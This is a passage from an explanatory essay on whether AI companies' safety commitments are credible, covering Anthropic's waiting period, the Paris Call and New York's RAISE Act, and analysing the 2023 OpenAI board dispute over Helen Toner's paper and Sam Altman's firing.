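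Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next ones. The wait is shorter than six weeks, but it applies to every new model. According to Lifland, keeping it up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, so the company can end it without breaking its word.

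Outsiders will often struggle to tell voluntary restraint from forced restraint. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious. Restraint also brings benefits. Amodei says many employees joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks new recruits to mention it to the companies they turned down. If this works, Anthropic spreads good norms, as *Decoding Intentions* supposed it was trying to do in 2023, but it also regains some of what it gave up by being cautious.

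In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with eight other companies and six countries. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that the document sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that skips a test can say that testing was not appropriate, so the promise barely constrains it. Signing also doesn't distinguish OpenAI from Anthropic, since both did it.

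### Can a law tie a company's hands?

Companies can't rewrite a law as they can their own promises, but the penalties for breaking it still have to be large enough to matter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require companies that develop large frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

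That is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, it would be 0.002%, or about ten minutes of revenue.

Suppose such a company has a serious incident and expects to lose $10 million in sales if it reports it. Even if the state is certain to find out, the company is $9 million better off hiding the incident and paying the $1 million fine. To make reporting the more profitable choice, the fine would have to be more than $10 million, or more than $20 million if the state caught only half of all violations.

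Besides facing a fine, a company that breaks the law may lose customers or government contracts, and employees who would tolerate a vague policy may refuse to help conceal something illegal. The act makes these reactions more likely because it sets a clear deadline, and anyone who knows when an incident happened can tell whether the company missed it. The law may therefore deter companies mostly through the same audiences that are supposed to enforce voluntary promises.

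Every company covered by a safety law has to obey it, so compliance is weak evidence of which ones would have been careful anyway. What a company does before a law passes, when it can still try to stop it, is better evidence. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI responded that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic similarly accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken strong safety rules, including the RAISE Act, while claiming to support oversight.

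Amodei's November essay calls for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models. Supporting such a law is weaker evidence of sincerity than pausing alone would be, because the law would also slow Anthropic's rivals and so disadvantage Anthropic less. But if the law passed, Anthropic could not drop the obligation as it dropped its own commitments in February, and it would have less reason to want to.

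## The dispute between Altman and Toner, and the paper's part in the board crisis

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board could still dismiss the chief executive of the business it controlled. Departures that year had shrunk the board from nine members to six. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were founders who worked at the company. The other three were independent directors: Toner, Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The six had clashed over who should fill the three empty seats, so the dispute over whether Toner should stay was also about who would control OpenAI.

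### From the paper to the firing

The public first learned of the dispute mostly from unnamed sources. The New York Times interviewed more than 25 people for its December 2023 account, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. According to that account, Altman called Toner after "Decoding Intentions" came out in October and told her it "could cause problems". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI's data collection at the time. Toner replied that the paper was merely academic. She offered to write an apology to the board, and Altman accepted the offer.

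Altman then emailed OpenAI's executives to say that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to the company. The email is better documented than the call because the Times saw it, as Futurism notes. Altman wrote that any amount of criticism from a director "carries a lot of weight". Senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether Toner should leave the board, according to a person involved in the conversations.

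Sutskever and the independent directors were meanwhile secretly discussing Altman's removal. On 16 November the four of them voted on a video call to dismiss him, and told him the next day. Their public statement accused him only of not being "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter saying they might follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the board resigned. Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, D'Angelo would stay on the board, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave it.

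Toner gave her side under her own name in interviews in December 2023 and May 2024. The sworn evidence comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, filed in 2024. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) explains. Lawyers questioned most of the main figures in 2025, and the court unsealed parts of those depositions in January 2026, according to Heath's *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Jurors in Oakland heard the case that spring.

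The directors' sworn testimony is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts from 2023, but it may not be independent of them. The unnamed people "familiar with the board's thinking" could include directors who later testified.

### What Toner's seat was worth

Dismissing Altman took four of the board's six votes, so the three independent directors could not do it alone. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever could not outvote them either, so the vacant seats stayed unfilled. If Toner had left, three votes would have been a majority of the remaining five.

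| Board | If Sutskever sided with Altman and Brockman | If Sutskever sided with the independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| Six directors, including Toner | 3–3, deadlock | 4–2 against Altman |
| Five directors, without Toner | 3–2 for Altman | 3–2 against Altman |

Days after the firing, the pseudonymous writer Gwern called the paper a "pretext" in a comment that Willison (2023) quoted. Gwern argued that if Toner left and Sutskever stayed loyal, Altman's side could have filled the vacancies with allies and kept its majority permanently. Gwern also noted that without Toner on the board, Sutskever could still have joined D'Angelo and McCauley to dismiss Altman. Gwern and other commentators inferred the motive from the vote count and from how Altman had behaved.

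Altman had some reason to count on Sutskever, who testified in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should be asked to leave, and had supported the idea "at least at one point". But Sutskever also testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors told Sutskever they worried he was testing their loyalty on Altman's behalf, according to a 2025 account by the journalist Keach Hagey, summarised in Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

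Getting Toner off the board would have been difficult even with Sutskever's help. If removing a director also took a majority, Altman needed a fourth vote from D'Angelo or McCauley. Without it, he had to persuade Toner to resign, which would have been easier if she believed her colleagues wanted her gone.

### Did the paper cause the firing?

The directors' main complaints were older than the paper or had nothing to do with it. Hagey's account starts in the summer of 2023, when a director learned by chance of a problem with OpenAI's Startup Fund. Months later, the board learned that Altman owned the fund. Sutskever then called Toner and suggested she talk to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who described Altman's management as toxic. Hagey also reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned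 that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

Transformer's *Book Review* concludes from Hagey's book that Murati and Sutskever instigated Altman's removal, and that people had wrongly credited it to the independent directors. Sutskever's testimony is consistent with this. At the independent directors' request, he wrote them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another.

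Two people familiar with the discussions told Time in December 2023 that the dispute over the paper was one of several incidents that convinced the four directors they could not trust Altman, but that it did not spur the decision to fire him. Toner said much the same in a May 2024 interview, which Marcus quotes in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*. She said the paper had been "way overplayed in the press" and that Altman's reaction to it was "another example" of conduct that damaged the board's trust.

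In video testimony that jurors watched in May 2026, she said the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. She attributed the firing to a "pattern of behavior" rather than any one action (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Her reasons included Altman's honesty, his resistance to oversight, complaints from two of his senior managers and "his manipulation of board processes", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

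Sutskever's testimony is the best evidence that the paper did not cause the firing. Toner has an obvious interest in playing down the paper, because a director who fires a chief executive for criticising her work looks petty. Sutskever, who disapproved of the paper, has no such interest, and he wanted Altman gone long before she published it.

The dispute over "Decoding Intentions" may still have affected when the board fired Altman. His attempt to remove Toner showed the other directors that they could soon lose the votes they needed, and they acted within weeks.

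### Was the paper a pretext?

Nobody seriously disputes that Altman tried to get Toner off the board, but it is an open question whether the paper was his real reason. A person familiar with his perspective told The New Yorker that he acknowledged he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove her, but denied trying to manipulate the board.

Gwern thought the paper could not have been the real reason for the dispute, since the passage Altman objected to was inoffensive and hardly anyone had read it. The link to the federal investigation was also weak, because the investigators were interested in data, while the passage praising Anthropic was about the timing of product releases.

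Sutskever's testimony, by contrast, suggests that Altman's annoyance could easily have been sincere. Sutskever wanted Altman dismissed, yet he too called the paper "a strange thing for her to do" and said he had thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He was not a perfectly neutral witness, however, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers. He also said he did not recall what the paper had criticised, only that it praised Anthropic.

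Some executives may have had another reason to want Toner gone. The Wall Street Journal reported that two days before Altman's firing, OpenAI leaders were worrying on an internal channel that the press would portray them as effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. The fraud conviction of its best-known follower, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was then hurting its reputation. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to the movement.

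Altman could have been angry about the paper and also seen that Toner's departure would suit him. The vote count shows that he stood to gain from it, but people often benefit from complaints they sincerely believe. The evidence supports the claim that he used the paper to argue for removing her, but it doesn't establish that he would have objected less if her seat had mattered less.

### Did Altman misreport a director's view?

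The most damaging allegation, reported by the Times, is that Altman falsely told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner removed. When they asked McCauley, she called this "absolutely false". OpenAI replied that her version "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations".

Toner made the accusation under her own name in May 2024, saying that Altman had started "lying to other board members in order to push me off the board". She repeated the substance under oath in a deposition. According to Field and Lopatto's (2026) summary, she testified that Altman told Sutskever another director had suggested she resign, and that this director denied having said so. The Ringer (2026) quotes her as saying more generally that Altman had "a habit of putting words in other people's mouths".

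Neither Toner nor McCauley heard Altman speak to Sutskever, so Sutskever is the obvious witness. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he did not remember the specifics of his discussion with Altman about Toner's possible departure. McCauley could confirm what she had or hadn't told Altman, but Piedmont Exedra's report of her testimony does not mention the episode. It describes broader "buckets of concerns" about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff.

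McCauley might have criticised the paper in a way that Altman mistook for support for removing Toner, and nobody has produced a recording of what she said. But the directors thought a misunderstanding was less likely because they had heard other stories about Altman telling different people different things.

The episode probably counted for more than its importance to the company would suggest, because the other directors could check it themselves by asking McCauley whether she wanted Toner gone. Much of Sutskever's memo, by contrast, was second-hand. Most of its screenshots came from Murati, and he admitted that he had not questioned several of the people it named. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

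When Altman testified on 12 May 2026, Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman had lied to or misled them. Altman rejected the charge. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

The directors treated Altman's conduct after the paper as evidence that he was dishonest, and they have said so consistently since 2023. This is the best supported of the three claims. Recollections of that conversation differ, so it remains unclear whether the directors were right about it.

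### What the outside review and the jury decided

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing, and published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale attributed the decision to a "breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust". The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but had moved hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns. It also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

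Both sides could find support in the review. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said it had found that the old board acted in good faith, the Daily Journal reported. When Toner accused Altman of lying two months later, OpenAI responded by citing the review, according to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup*. But the finding that trust broke down does not establish who was to blame, and the summary contains no conclusion about what Altman said about McCauley. Toner and McCauley had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", as quoted in Techlife News' *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN* (2024).

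The trial did not settle the matter either. The jury ruled against Musk because he had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations, according to a news summary on Feedbagel's *Elon Musk's combative cross-examination undermines his court testimony*. The jury did not have to decide whether Altman had lied to his directors or whether they were right to dismiss him. Musk's lawyers had used the firing mainly to attack Altman's credibility as a witness.

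### May a director publish such a comparison?

Ann Skeet, who writes on leadership ethics, argued in Fortune (2023) that Toner should have resigned before writing the paper. Directors owe their organisation a duty of loyalty, and Skeet thought that writing about the company while sitting on its board could breach that duty. Altman's point about the weight of a director's criticism supports her argument. A regulator can discount a competitor's criticism of OpenAI, but will assume that a director has seen the company from the inside. Readers may therefore take a director's remark as inside information, even when it comes entirely from public sources.

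Toner defended the paper on grounds of academic independence. OpenAI had appointed her knowing that she worked at a research centre on AI policy, and such a centre could hardly study how AI companies signal their intentions without including the best-known one. Softening the comparison to protect OpenAI would have misled CSET's readers.

Toner's duties as a director also depended on OpenAI's legal form as a nonprofit. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid to testify, told the jury that directors of a nonprofit owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and that it has no owners whose profits they must protect. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and it says it will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve this. A director who praises a rival for being careful is not obviously disloyal to that mission.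 After Altman was fired, Toner took this reasoning much further, telling executives that even the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".

Skeet answered that OpenAI cannot pursue any mission if its staff leave or its money runs out. A director therefore can't justify every criticism by appealing to the mission, and still has to judge whether publishing it will do more good than harm.

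Events after the firing made Toner's praise of Anthropic look worse to her critics. That weekend the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled Toner as the most supportive director, and she testified that she had thought it "an option worth considering" among difficult ones. OpenAI's lawyer also pointed out in Sutskever's deposition that Holden Karnofsky, long associated with Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Toner should have expected questions about her connections to a competitor she had praised in print, but none of this shows that she wrote the paper to help Anthropic. The merger talks were brief, they began only after the board dismissed Altman, and Sutskever remembered no other director opposing them.

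Resigning first, as Skeet advised, would have removed the conflict of interest. It would also have left five directors and given Altman a majority for as long as Sutskever backed him. Toner had less drastic options, such as showing the board the passage before publication or leaving the comparison to her co-authors.
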